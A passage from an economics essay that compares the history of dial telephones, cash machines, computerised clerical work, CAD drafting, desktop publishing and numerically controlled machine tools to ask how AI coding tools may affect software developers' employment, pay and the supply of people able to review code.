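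The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor interviewed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a survey published in 1933. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including 10 in shops, 8 in offices, 7 at private switchboards and 4 in factories. The other 27, more than a third, had done neither, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have stopped working anyway. Many of the women who found work again had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

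### Young women who came later

Women who reached working age after a cutover did much better. The share of young white, American-born women who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share who worked at all did not fall, and no more of them married or stayed in school. Other occupations had grown instead. The next table shows the change in each occupation's share of working women, in percentage points.

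| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Office machine operators | +0.03 | +0.06 |

Typists and stenographers earned about as much as operators, while restaurant workers earned less. In their earlier summary, Feigenbaum and Gross report that working women aged 19 to 22 ended up in jobs with similar pay, but those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in worse-paid ones.

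The finding that employment held steady is less certain than it sounds. The margin of error on the employment rate is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the data can't quite rule out that every lost operator job meant one fewer young woman employed. The growth of particular occupations is better evidence. Restaurant work's share grew by 0.81 points for the two age groups together, compared with the 0.06 points expected if would-be operators had spread across other jobs in proportion to each occupation's size.

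### Why other work appeared

Feigenbaum and Gross tested six explanations for the recovery. One was that wages fell until employers were willing to hire everyone. They found no sign of lower pay in converted cities in the 1940 census, but that test relied on only 72 cutovers and could have missed a change of up to 10%. Another was that the young women took jobs from other groups. That should have raised the women's share of secretarial or restaurant work, but it did not rise.

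Dial service also didn't create other jobs for young women in the telephone industry or extra jobs for them at private switchboards. The new maintenance jobs went mostly to men. Dial service probably did little to help other businesses grow, since AT&T usually raised its rates at a cutover, citing the cost of the equipment, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Growth in demand, which gave weavers more work as cloth got cheaper, therefore can't explain the recovery. Other new technologies don't seem to explain it either, since the numbers of electricians, car mechanics and truck drivers did not rise after cutovers.

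Feigenbaum and Gross favour the remaining explanation, reinstatement in other occupations, in which employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. A doctor who had been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff could now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. The census data fit this explanation, because most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries.

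But Feigenbaum and Gross found no such pattern in restaurants, which replaced more of the lost jobs than offices did. Secretarial work made up for only about a third of the loss. The argument that new demand made up for the rest depends on ruling out other explanations, and the wage test is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall in pay.

The recovery was also weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, because young women had fewer other openings there. Employers who are cutting staff have little reason to create new jobs, and young women's employment did fall after a cutover in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. The drop was larger where the slump was deeper.

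### Why full conversion took until 1978

Almon Strowger invented mechanical switching in 1889. Small independent companies adopted it before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

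Feigenbaum and Gross attribute AT&T's first thirty years of delay partly to poor equipment and partly to how many other activities depended on operators. Operators helped confused callers, monitored calls and supplied the records for billing. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T assigned letters to the numbers and had callers dial the first letters of the name. AT&T also needed new telephones, directories, buildings and accounting methods, and it had to teach the public to dial.

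Their model shows why a firm in this position may wait. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, combines switching with a task specific to that activity. Automating either task saves α/2, and using the same kind of technology for both saves β.

| What the firm automates | Cost per activity | Example with α = 0.2 and β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Switching only | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
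| Both tasks | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

In the example, a machine that switches calls more cheaply still raises the firm's costs if the firm changes nothing else. Automating everything would lower costs, but the firm would have to buy new equipment throughout.

The later delay, from 1919 to 1978, had more to do with town size. Because possible connections grow roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, machines saved far more in a city than in a village. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. The Depression slowed conversion, and a wartime copper shortage nearly stopped it. AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly probably wasn't the main cause, because state-owned services were also slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's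 conversion lasted from 1912 to 1991.

### What the operators' history means for software

Feigenbaum and Gross's results are good news for young people who would have become programmers and are willing to do something else. Local labour markets replaced a large entry-level job within a few years, at least outside the worst slumps. But the new jobs were in offices and restaurants, so the operators' history is no reason to expect that the next generation will find work in software. Employment of young software developers may also fall much faster than total developer employment. Similarly, in the 1930s the number of young women working as operators fell by about 60%, while the total number of operators fell by 16%.

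The adjustment may also be harder for programmers than it was for operators. Dial service spread from city to city over six decades and did not automate typing or waiting tables. AI coding tools are available everywhere at once, and AI can also do much of the office work that displaced programmers might turn to. But software work includes many more tasks than connecting calls did, so automating its core task would not necessarily eliminate nearly the whole job.

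Losing the operators' skill did little harm, because people could tell whether a dial exchange worked without knowing how to run a switchboard. Callers noticed when they reached a wrong number, and technicians with different training repaired the equipment. The operators who stayed on for long-distance and emergency calls tended to be older and more experienced, and AT&T no longer needed to hire many beginners. Software faults, by contrast, can stay hidden for years, and most of the people who look for them learned how by writing code. If would-be programmers find good jobs elsewhere, the labour market will have adjusted, but fewer people will be able to check the code.

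## Why did bank tellers, bookkeepers and inventory clerks fare differently?

Cash machines did only part of a bank teller's work, whereas dial exchanges did nearly all of a telephone operator's. American banks employed more tellers in 2010 than in 1970, but the growth had other causes too, and teller jobs have declined steeply since 2010. The decline and the other causes make this a weaker example of what economists often cite it to show, that a machine can take over an occupation's core task without destroying the occupation. Computers took over routine office work in the same decades, with even more varied results. Accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

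### Tellers and the cash machine

Tellers cashed cheques, took deposits and paid out money, and they needed about a month of training. The first American cash machine appeared in 1969, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019). The essayist David Oks reports in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) that a machine transaction cost the bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 at the counter. The United States had 31 machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 per million in 2000.

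No single series of teller numbers covers the whole period, so the table combines several.

| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | |
| 1985 | 500,000 | |
| 2002 | 527,000 | |
| 2010 | about 600,000 | 332,000 |
| 2016 | | 235,000 |
| 2022 | | 164,000 |

The totals for 1970 and 2010 come from the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, and the full-time counts come from Oks. The totals for 1985 and 2002 come from econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), based on a chart by Bessen. According to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), Bessen had to assemble his data from scattered sources, so small changes in the totals may not mean much.

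Much of the growth in teller jobs came before cash machines were common. The number of tellers rose by about two-thirds between 1970 and 1985, when the country had only 60,000 machines. It rose by 5% between 1985 and 2002, while the number of machines grew to 352,000.

Bessen argues that teller jobs survived because cash machines made branches cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004, the machines helped cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13. Banks competing for customers responded to the lower costs by opening more branches, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%.

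By these figures, the new branches made up for most, but not all, of the lost jobs. A bank with 100 urban branches in 1988 would have had 2,000 tellers. In 2004 it would have had 143 branches with 13 tellers each, or 1,859 tellers, 7% fewer. It would have needed 154 branches to keep all 2,000. The national total may have grown because of branches outside the cities, or because the two sets of figures count tellers differently.

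Deregulation also gave banks a reason to open branches. American law had restricted branches in other states, which encouraged banks to use cash machines because a machine did not legally count as a branch. In a passage that Oks quotes, David Autor attributes some of the new branches to a wave of deregulation. If deregulation alone would have led the bank in the example to open 25 of its 43 new branches, with 20 tellers in each, then without cash machines the bank would have had 2,500 tellers in 2004 rather than 1,859. The more branch growth deregulation caused, the more teller jobs the machines eliminated. Bessen's account does not separate the two causes.

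The tellers who remained did different work. Banks wanted them to get to know customers, especially small businesses, and sell them loans, credit cards and investments. Bessen argues that these skills became more valuable as handling cash became less important. This change would have been hard to predict from a list of tellers' tasks in the 1970s. Autor and his colleague Neil Thompson used an AI model to sort the tasks in a 1977 government handbook of occupations, and it classed all of a teller's tasks as routine.

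### Mobile banking and the decline after 2010

The number of full-time tellers halved between 2010 and 2022, which Oks attributes to the smartphone. Customers who could deposit a cheque or check a balance on their phones had little reason to visit a branch, so banks closed branches. Branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30%. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

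The timing supports this explanation. Cash machines were already widespread by 2010, and banks had about as many tellers that year as in 2007, so the financial crisis was probably not the main cause. Most of the drop in branches per person also came in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking earlier. But closures cannot explain the whole decline. The number of full-time tellers fell by more than the number of branches, so the remaining branches must have employed fewer of them too. Some of those jobs may have become part-time, which would count as a loss in Oks's figures.

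The reassuring account of bank tellers stayed popular well after their numbers began to fall. In October 2019, Brookings was still presenting tellers as workers whose jobs had survived the cash machine. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, has said in an interview about AI that the country has more tellers today than when the cash machine was created. Oks calls this wrong, but his figures don't settle the question because they count only full-time tellers, whereas the 1970 total appears to count all tellers. They do show that the trend has reversed.

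Oks concludes from the tellers' case that automating tasks within an existing way of doing business rarely eliminates the workers, because people are still needed for whatever the machine can't do. He argues that workers lose their jobs when a new way of doing business makes their tasks unnecessary, as mobile banking did for tellers. On this view, AI that writes code inside an ordinary software team should displace few people.

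Johnson (2026), in *Stop Using the ATM-Didn’t-Kill-Jobs Story to Reassure Developers About AI*, rightly objects that typing pools, switchboard operators and lift operators all disappeared through task automation alone. Telephone companies sold the same service before and after dialling, and most operators' jobs still disappeared. If Oks replied that dialling was a new way of telephoning because callers made the connection themselves, he would have to call cash machines a new way of banking, since they also let customers do the work themselves. His distinction would then no longer separate dialling from cash machines.

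Johnson suggests two conditions that protected tellers. The automated task belonged to a wider dealing with the customer that was valuable in itself, and cheaper branches led banks to open more of them. Operators met neither condition, because little of their job remained after dialling and extra local calls no longer needed anyone to connect them. Tellers lost the protection when customers stopped coming to branches. These conditions fit the record better than Oks's rule, and they allow for decline with or without a new kind of product. (Johnson's other example, manual weavers, is less apt, since factory weaving jobs multiplied while hand weavers were losing their livelihoods.)

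### The loss behind the steady total

The number of tellers held up partly because banking was growing. Suppose a bank with 100 employees, 30 of them tellers, grows to 200 employees and still has 30 tellers. No teller job has disappeared, but there would be 60 if tellers had kept their share of the staff.

Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, make this comparison for the whole country, using census data from 1980 to 2012. The two economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, developed the method to study software workers. They found that teller employment was roughly flat from about 1980. If tellers had kept their share of employment in the industries where they worked, their numbers would have shown "dramatic growth". Something specific to tellers was therefore reducing the need for them long before most of the decline that Oks describes. Cash machines are the obvious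 candidate, though the method can't separate their effect from that of anything else that led banks to employ relatively fewer tellers.

The comparison takes the growth of banking as given. If cash machines helped banks grow by making branches cheaper, some of the missing teller jobs would not have existed without the machines either. Crane and Soto acknowledge that their method cannot capture this. The number of missing jobs therefore measures how far banks moved away from using tellers, and may overstate how many jobs the machines eliminated overall.

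Crane and Soto found the same kind of loss among bookkeepers and telephone operators, but the industries that employed them didn't grow enough to offset it, so total employment in these occupations fell. Data entry work declined from the 1990s, perhaps because companies moved it abroad. Automation reduced the need for both tellers and bookkeepers, and they fared differently mainly because growth offset more of the loss for tellers. If the software industry keeps growing, that growth could hide a similar loss of developers' jobs for decades.

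### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Headcounts also leave out pay. In 1980, computers were about to take over much of the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) reports what happened to both occupations, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

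| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: jobs | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson argue that computers took over different parts of accounting clerks' and inventory clerks' jobs. Computers did the easier bookkeeping for accounting clerks, who were left mainly with solving problems and making decisions that required specialised knowledge. For inventory clerks, computers did the harder work, such as working out prices, and left the counting, weighing and stocking. Fewer people could do the remaining accounting work, so it paid more, while almost anybody could do the remaining inventory work, so more people entered the job and it paid less.

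Their model puts tasks and people on a single scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A person with expertise e can do every task up to e. Machines can do every task up to a level I, which rises as technology improves. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, the hardest of which is at level φ, and everyone in the occupation must do all the tasks that machines can't. (Every job also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and which the model assumes no machine takes over.) A person can therefore enter the occupation if

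φ ≤ max(e, I)

Suppose an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6 and a town's 1,000 people are spread evenly along the scale, so 400 of them are qualified. If machines learn every task up to 0.3, the same 400 are qualified, but each produces more because machines do the easier work, and their pay rises. Pay keeps rising until machines reach 0.6, when all 1,000 people can do the job and pay drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work. Employment jumps as people enter the occupation, then gradually shrinks as further automation draws them into other occupations.

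In the example, removing the easier tasks did not disqualify anyone. Autor and Thompson write that automation of this kind "reduces the set of qualified workers", but in their equations the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies, so removing an easy task doesn't change who does. Employment falls only relative to occupations that have just opened to more workers. The model therefore doesn't explain why half a million accounting clerks' jobs disappeared. Either the job acquired harder tasks, which would disqualify some workers, or businesses needed a limited amount of bookkeeping and fewer clerks could do it. Autor and Thompson exclude the second explanation by assuming that demand is elastic, though they concede that the explanation is plausible.

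Average real pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter between 1980 and 2018. Relative to that average, accounting clerks' pay rose by only about a tenth and inventory clerks' pay fell by about 30%. A 13% fall in real pay would hardly lead employers to nearly triple their inventory staff, so demand for the work must have grown as well.

### How Autor and Thompson measured expertise

Two clerical occupations are too few to test a theory, so Autor and Thompson compared 303, which together cover nearly all US workers. They took task descriptions from government handbooks of 1977 and 2018 and scored the words in them. A word counts as expert if it is rare and appears mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it nearly always appears in writing about economics, while "pernicious" is also uncommon but doesn't qualify because it appears in law, medicine, literature and many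 other subjects. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

They compared task descriptions using a language model that converts each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that have similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no task in the same occupation in 2018 had a similar description, and a 2018 task as added if none in 1977 did. An occupation's expertise rises if it loses tasks that score below its average or gains tasks that score above it.

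The method is crude in places. Managers score too low because their tasks are described in vague terms such as "improve efficiency". The word "mop" is so rare in print that it would count as expert vocabulary without a correction for words that nine-year-olds know. But the scores do predict pay, even among occupations whose workers have similar education.

In a ranking of occupations by expertise, proofreaders are a quarter of the way up and electricians are three-quarters of the way up. A rise in expertise equal to about three-quarters of the distance between them went with an 18% rise in pay. A rise one-tenth as large went with a fall in employment of about 5%. Removing expert tasks had the opposite effects. The number of tasks mattered separately. Occupations that gained 10% more tasks had about 14% more employment and 3% higher pay.

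These relationships could have arisen for reasons other than automation, so Autor and Thompson also predicted each occupation's change in expertise from its 1977 tasks alone, assuming it would lose all the routine ones. Two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared over the next four decades were routine. Pay rose in occupations predicted to become more expert and fell in those predicted to become less expert.

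The employment result was much weaker. Across 300 occupations, the predicted change in expertise had no detectable effect on employment. A strong effect appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had shrunk sharply, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They justify this by saying that the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. But people who ask whether an occupation will survive are asking whether that assumption holds. The test also had to leave out bank tellers and typists, because their tasks were all routine and none remained once routine tasks were removed.

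Autor and Thompson's evidence is therefore good on whether pay rose or fell, but less reliable on employment. Even on pay, changes in expertise alone account for only about 4% of the differences between occupations. Autor and Thompson also could not tell how much of the change in pay happened to people who stayed in an occupation and how much came from a change in who did the job.

### Did spreadsheets turn clerks into accountants?

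A popular claim is that spreadsheets eliminated 400,000 accounting clerk jobs in the United States and created 600,000 jobs for accountants. A spreadsheet recalculates a whole table when one number changes, which once took a clerk hours by hand. If the claim is right, the new accountant jobs more than replaced the lost clerk jobs.

Autor and Thompson's census figures confirm the loss of clerks, showing a fall of about 510,000 between 1980 and 2018, somewhat more than claimed. Crane and Soto's results also suggest that the cause was specific to bookkeeping, since bookkeepers lost ground within the industries that employed them. But neither result separates the effect of spreadsheets from that of accounting packages, databases and electronic payments, which arrived in the same decades and took over some of the same work.

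The 600,000 accountants are much weaker evidence, even if the number is accurate. The economy grew, so more businesses needed accounts and tax returns. To credit the spreadsheet, one would have to show that accountants became a larger share of the staff in the industries that employed them, and that faster calculation was the reason. Managers may plausibly have asked for more forecasts once a forecast took minutes, but we can't infer that from a rising headcount alone.

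The clerks themselves may not have benefited from the net gain of 200,000 jobs. Many accounting jobs require a degree that a 40-year-old bookkeeper may not have had. As with the telephone operators, the new work may have gone mainly to people who entered the labour market later.

### Is coding the easy part of software work or the expert part?

Autor and Thompson's model gives opposite forecasts for software developers, depending on where coding ranks among their tasks.

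If writing code is the easier part of the job, and the harder part is finding out what users need, choosing a design and foreseeing how a change will affect the rest of the system, then AI would affect developers as the computer affected accounting clerks. Pay would rise, and people who can write code but can't do the harder work would no longer find jobs as developers. Developers may also do the remaining work better because they have more time for it. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, calls this the focus mechanism, and gives the example of a lawyer who spends less time reviewing documents and more on strategy. Johnson cites a survey in which the most senior engineers used AI agents more than any other group. This fits this view, although the survey measured who uses the tools, not who gains from them.

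Now suppose coding is the expert part. Many people know what a program should do. A ward nurse can explain how a fair rota works, but until recently could not build software to create one, because that took years of learning to program. If AI removes this barrier, software work becomes more like inventory work, with more people doing it for lower pay.

Autor and Thompson stress that the same task can be expert work in one occupation and supporting work in another, so both forecasts may be right for different people. Coding is probably the hardest task for a programmer who writes code to somebody else's design, but it may not be for a developer who also designs the system. Programmers' pay could therefore fall while developers' pay rises.

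The two forecasts could also come true one after the other. In the model, machines take over the easiest tasks first, so pay in an occupation rises until they reach the hardest task and then drops. Cash machines stopped at a fixed set of transactions, but Johnson argues that AI coding tools have no such obvious limit, since their makers are already working to extend them to design and architecture. Several years of rising pay for developers would then be weak evidence that their jobs were safe.

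Telling these cases apart requires looking at both pay and employment. A change in the expertise a job requires alters how many people can do it, which moves pay and employment in opposite directions, while a change in demand for the work moves them in the same direction. The table shows the most likely explanation for each combination of changes in developers' pay and employment relative to other occupations.

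| | Employment falls | Employment rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay rises** | AI took the easier tasks | Demand for developers grew |
| **Pay falls** | Demand for developers shrank | AI took the expert tasks |

Several of these changes can happen at once, so the table shows only the strongest. Average pay also rises when firms stop hiring juniors, as it did with the bakers' apprentices, and this will make it seem that AI has taken the easier tasks. It is better to track the pay of the same people, or of people with equal experience. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average pay around 2022, but a changing mix of workers could hide one.

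Data on new hires would also help. If coding was the expert part of the work, we would expect employers to fill software jobs with people who have never studied programming, and to pay them less than earlier recruits. If it was the easier part, we would expect employers to ask for more experience in job advertisements, and the pay gap between senior and junior developers to widen. A count of developers would miss some newcomers because they have other job titles, such as a nurse who builds a rota program.

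Job descriptions are a poor guide to which forecast applies. Crane and Soto note that the government's list of tasks for software developers barely mentions coding, although developers asked to describe their duties often say they write code. A measure based on that list, like Autor and Thompson's, would change little if AI took over all the coding.

Employers can also divide a job's tasks among different workers. Autor and Thompson assume that each worker must do everything the machine can't, but Gans expects software firms to separate oversight, dealings with clients and technical work. A firm might have ten people who describe what they want to an AI and one highly paid engineer who reviews the results. Averaging over all eleven could make software work look less expert, when the firm had split it into an easy job and a very hard one.

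The model fits software least well where it assumes that nobody needs expertise in a task once a machine does it. This is nearly true of arithmetic, since accounting clerks don't have to check a computer's sums. But as long as people have to review what AI writes, they need much of the knowledge it would take to write the code themselves. While employers require that review, AI can't fully open the occupation to people who don't understand code. If employers stop requiring it, pay may fall and employment may rise, as happened with inventory clerks, but most of the newcomers couldn't tell whether the code was right.

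## What happens when a task moves to another occupation?

A new tool can make a specialist's task so easy that people in a neighbouring occupation start doing it themselves. People may then do the task more than ever while the specialists lose their work. Engineers took over much of the drawing that drafters used to do, and managers began typing their own letters. With automatic machine tools, employers could choose whether machinists or office staff wrote the programs.

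### Why people stop handing a task over

An invented example shows how this can happen even if the specialist remains faster and cheaper. An engineer earns $60 an hour and a drafter, who makes technical drawings, earns $30. By hand, a drawing takes the drafter 10 hours, and the engineer spends another 2 hours explaining the design and checking the result. Drawing it alone would take the engineer 12 hours. A computer program then makes both four times as fast at drawing.

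| | Drafter draws, engineer explains and checks | Engineer draws alone |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $300 + $120 = $420 | $720 |
| With the program | $75 + $120 = $195 | $180 |

The program speeds up drawing equally for the engineer and the drafter, but it doesn't shorten the two hours of explaining and checking, which now cost more than the drafter's work. In this example, it becomes cheaper for the engineer to draw alone once drawing is more than 3.5 times as fast. Part of the saving comes from no longer having a second person check the drawing.

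The engineer must also be able to judge the drawing. That was no obstacle here, because engineers had been checking drafters' work all along.

### Drafters and computer-aided design

Before computers, drafters at drawing boards turned the sketches, specifications and calculations of engineers and architects into exact drawings. They also filled in details the designer had left open, such as the number and kind of fasteners in a machine. Computer-aided design (CAD), which lets people draw and revise on a screen, spread in the 1980s.

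Forecasters at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) saw early on that CAD would hurt drafters. In *Occupational employment projections through 1995*, Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein (1983) expected the number of drafters to grow by only 5% between 1982 and 1995, compared with 49% for engineers. The agency's next forecasts were more hopeful. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) compared one of them with what happened.

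| | 1988 | Forecast for 2000 | Actual 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 319,000 | 358,000 | 296,000 |
| Architects | 86,000 | 107,000 | 105,000 |
| Civil engineers | 186,000 | 219,000 | 206,000 |
| Mechanical engineers | 225,000 | 269,000 | 223,000 |

The number of drafters for every 100 people in the other three occupations fell from 64 in 1988 to 55 in 2000. Those three occupations together grew by 7%, while total US employment grew by 22%. Designers therefore seem to have taken on more of the drawing without employers hiring many more of them.

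A forecast like this can fail because industries grow at unexpected rates or because they employ an unexpected mix of workers. Alpert and Auyer corrected each mistake separately. Using the right industry sizes would have raised the error for drafters from 21% to 25%, while using the right mix of workers would have reduced it to 6%. Drafters had experienced an occupation-specific shock, meaning a change in employment that growth or decline in their industries doesn't explain. CAD is the likely cause, though the calculation can't separate its effect from other reasons to employ fewer drafters, such as sending drafting work abroad.

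The number of drafters kept falling, but the size of the decline is uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2008) counted 253,000 drafters in 2006, and its profile *Drafters*, updated in August 2026, gives 180,200 for 2025. Surveys that ask households about their jobs start from a much lower number. FRED's *Employed full time* (2020), a data series from the St. Louis branch of the US central bank, has 185,000 full-time drafters in 2000 and 150,000 in 2008. The software engineer Congdon cites another count that fell only from 200,000 in 2000 to 193,000 in 2023. Drafters became a smaller share of the workforce on all of these measures, but none shows a collapse like that of telephone operators.

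The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the weak outlook partly to CAD and related software, which let engineers and architects do many tasks that drafters used to do. But drafters have kept some of the work. The agency expects mechanical drafting jobs to fall by 6% between 2025 and 2035, while architectural and civil drafting jobs grow by 5% because building designers use drafters more in the early stages. Drafting is a smaller occupation forty years after CAD arrived, but the median drafter still earned $68,090 in May 2025, a third more than the median American worker.

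A drafting room was also a place to learn. Juniors start by revising details on existing drawings and then take on more complex ones, according to the career guide Vault. They can then become checkers, who look for mistakes in other people's drawings, or design drafters and eventually chief drafters. Checkers had therefore spent time drawing before they checked other people's work. Drafters also moved into jobs such as engineering assistant, sales engineer and production foreman.

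Employment counts don't follow individuals, so it is harder to tell how many drafters became engineers. Drafters now typically need a two-year associate's degree, while engineers usually enter with a four-year bachelor's degree. As engineers do more of their own drawing, fewer people without a bachelor's degree can earn a wage while studying engineers' designs. But the loss of drafting jobs did not cut off the supply of engineers, because engineering schools kept training them. Software depends more on its junior jobs, because many senior developers learned to judge code by writing it at work.

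### Typesetters, typists and secretaries

Typesetters, also called compositors, arranged text into columns and pages for printing, first in metal type and later on photographic machines. Desktop publishing arrived in the mid-1980s, when page-layout programs and laser printers let editors and graphic designers produce print-ready pages on office computers. Before that, Silvestri and colleagues had counted 104,000 typesetters and compositors in 1982 and expected the number to fall to about 97,000 in 1995.

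Some occupations related to typesetting grew. Alpert and Auyer report that the number of artists and commercial artists in the United States rose from 216,000 to 287,000 between 1988 and 2000. Proofreaders and copy markers, who check text for errors, increased from 33,000 to 44,000, although the government had forecast a slight fall. Page layout was only one part of a commercial artist's job, so most of that growth may have had other causes. Still, the increase in proofreaders is a reminder that work needs checking even after it moves to new people.

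A strong union protected typesetters at some large newspapers. In 1974 the printers' union in New York let the *Times* and the *Daily News* automate typesetting in return for guaranteeing their existing printers jobs for life. The papers had little reason to replace printers who retired or took a buyout. The agreement therefore protected incumbents but closed the trade to apprentices. With dial telephones, by contrast, incumbent operators lost the most, while young women found other work.

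A software company could reach the same result without a union by keeping its experienced developers and hiring no juniors. It would have plenty of skilled reviewers for twenty years, and its headcount would fall only slowly. The problem would show up much sooner in the ages of its staff. Newspapers could manage without their typesetters' skills because any editor can see a crooked column, but a software company whose last reviewers retire has nobody else who can find the faults in its code.

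Typing moved to an even wider group. *The case of the disappearing secretary*, by the British technology journalist Manthorpe, describes how a manager would dictate a memo to a secretary, who took it down in shorthand, typed it, copied it and filed it. Manthorpe also interviewed his mother, who had been a secretary since the 1970s. She went on maternity leave in 1982, and when she returned, the bosses had started typing for themselves. She moved into selling computer leases and did well.

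The change took decades across the whole occupation. The number of American typists fell from 922,000 in 1984 to 662,000 in 1995, although the government had expected slight growth. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (1997) explains that analysts knew word processors would reduce the need for typists but underestimated by how much. Manthorpe's figures are about 250,000 typists around 2000 and about 45,000 today.

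Secretaries did more than type, and their numbers held up for longer. Excluding legal and medical secretaries, the United States had 2.90 million secretaries in 1988 and 2.85 million in 2000, according to Alpert and Auyer, though the government had forecast 3.29 million for 2000. Much of their remaining work later moved too, as office staff began to book their own travel and arrange meetings themselves. Some of it was done under new job titles in fields such as human resources and compliance.

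Employment statistics can't record most of this, because a manager who types for an hour a day is still counted as a manager. Far more people can type now than when typing was a specialist's job, because managers had to learn it to take over the task. Standards also changed. Manthorpe cites a 1996 British study which found that people expected better-looking documents but accepted a few bullet points in place of full minutes. Detailed minutes were no longer worth the trouble once nobody in the room knew shorthand.

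### Who programs a machine tool?

In these office jobs, the person who needed the result took over the task. With machine tools, it was possible that managers would instead take a skill away from the people who had it and give it to another group.

A machinist cuts metal parts to exact dimensions on machines such as lathes and drills. Much of the skill is in planning the cuts, choosing speeds and noticing when something goes wrong. A numerically controlled machine tool instead follows a program, originally a series of numbers on punched tape. Somebody has to translate the drawing of a part into that program, either the machinist or a programmer in an office who never touches the machine.

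A rival technique called record-playback would have kept machinists central to the work. A machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records the movements, and the machine then repeats them for every further part. *Forces of Production*, by the historian David Noble, argues that this and other methods were as promising as numerical control, and that managers rejected them because they left control with skilled workers. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control. On Noble's account, the machinists' loss resulted partly from choices by managers and the military, and the technology could have developed differently.

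Several facts support Noble. General Electric, which had developed record-playback, went through the largest strike in its history in 1946. Noble reports in *Social Choice in Machine Design* that managers considered record-playback defective because it still needed machinists to make the recordings, and that suppliers marketed numerical control as a "management system". The economic case for numerical control was also unclear. The military spent $62 million on development alone, the early machines performed poorly, and small firms couldn't afford them. The sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed large metalworking shops in the late 1960s and found that planning and control had moved from the shop floor to the office.

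This is good evidence that managers wanted more control, but weaker evidence that their wish decided the outcome. Record-playback also had technical shortcomings, and it could only repeat a part that somebody had already made by hand. That was a serious limit for the Air Force, which wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves. The reference publisher EBSCO attributes the success of numerical control both to its ability to automate general-purpose machine tools and to the greater authority it gave managers. Because both reasons favored numerical control, it is hard to know whether engineers would have chosen differently under managers who trusted machinists.

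B. Kuttner, who ran a company supplying computer systems to tool and die makers, objected in a letter published in The New York Review of Books in 1984. Kuttner wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make small batches to order and mostly have fewer than fifty employees. In these shops an experienced machinist planned the cuts and ran the machine, and Kuttner had never seen the technology succeed any other way. By this account, numerical control gave machinists more of the intellectual work.

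James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, replied by citing a 1983 industry survey that contradicts Kuttner's figure. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines and 60% of all machine tools, so by then the new machines were no more concentrated in big plants than the old ones. Fallows also thought Noble had overstated the case that automation inevitably deskills workers. He expected Kuttner's description to become more typical as prices fell and smaller shops bought the machines.

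Kuttner did agree with Noble that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting. Machinists therefore programmed the same kind of machine in some workplaces and loaded parts and watched it in others. In Norway, Noble adds, the law required employers to collaborate with workers when introducing computer-controlled machines, and machinists kept more of the programming. The machine made it possible to move programming to an office, but whether it moved depended on firms and the laws and unions they dealt with.

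Employment figures fit a mixed outcome. According to Alpert and Auyer, the number of American machinists rose from 397,000 to 418,000 between 1988 and 2000, and the number of operators of numerically controlled machines rose from 64,000 to 86,000. Over the same years, jobs setting up or running lathes, drills and other individual cutting machines fell from 293,000 to 220,000. These counts don't show who wrote the programs, so they can't settle the argument about skill.

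Moving the programming was also harder than its supporters expected. According to Noble, the developers assumed that writing programs would be trivial because they did not know how much machinists understood from experience. A program with no errors could still ruin a part if the metal was harder than usual or the tool was worn, so somebody beside the machine had to notice the problem and step in. An employer who moved all the planning to the office still relied on that person's judgement, but newcomers on the shop floor had fewer chances to develop it.

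### Who would take over coding?

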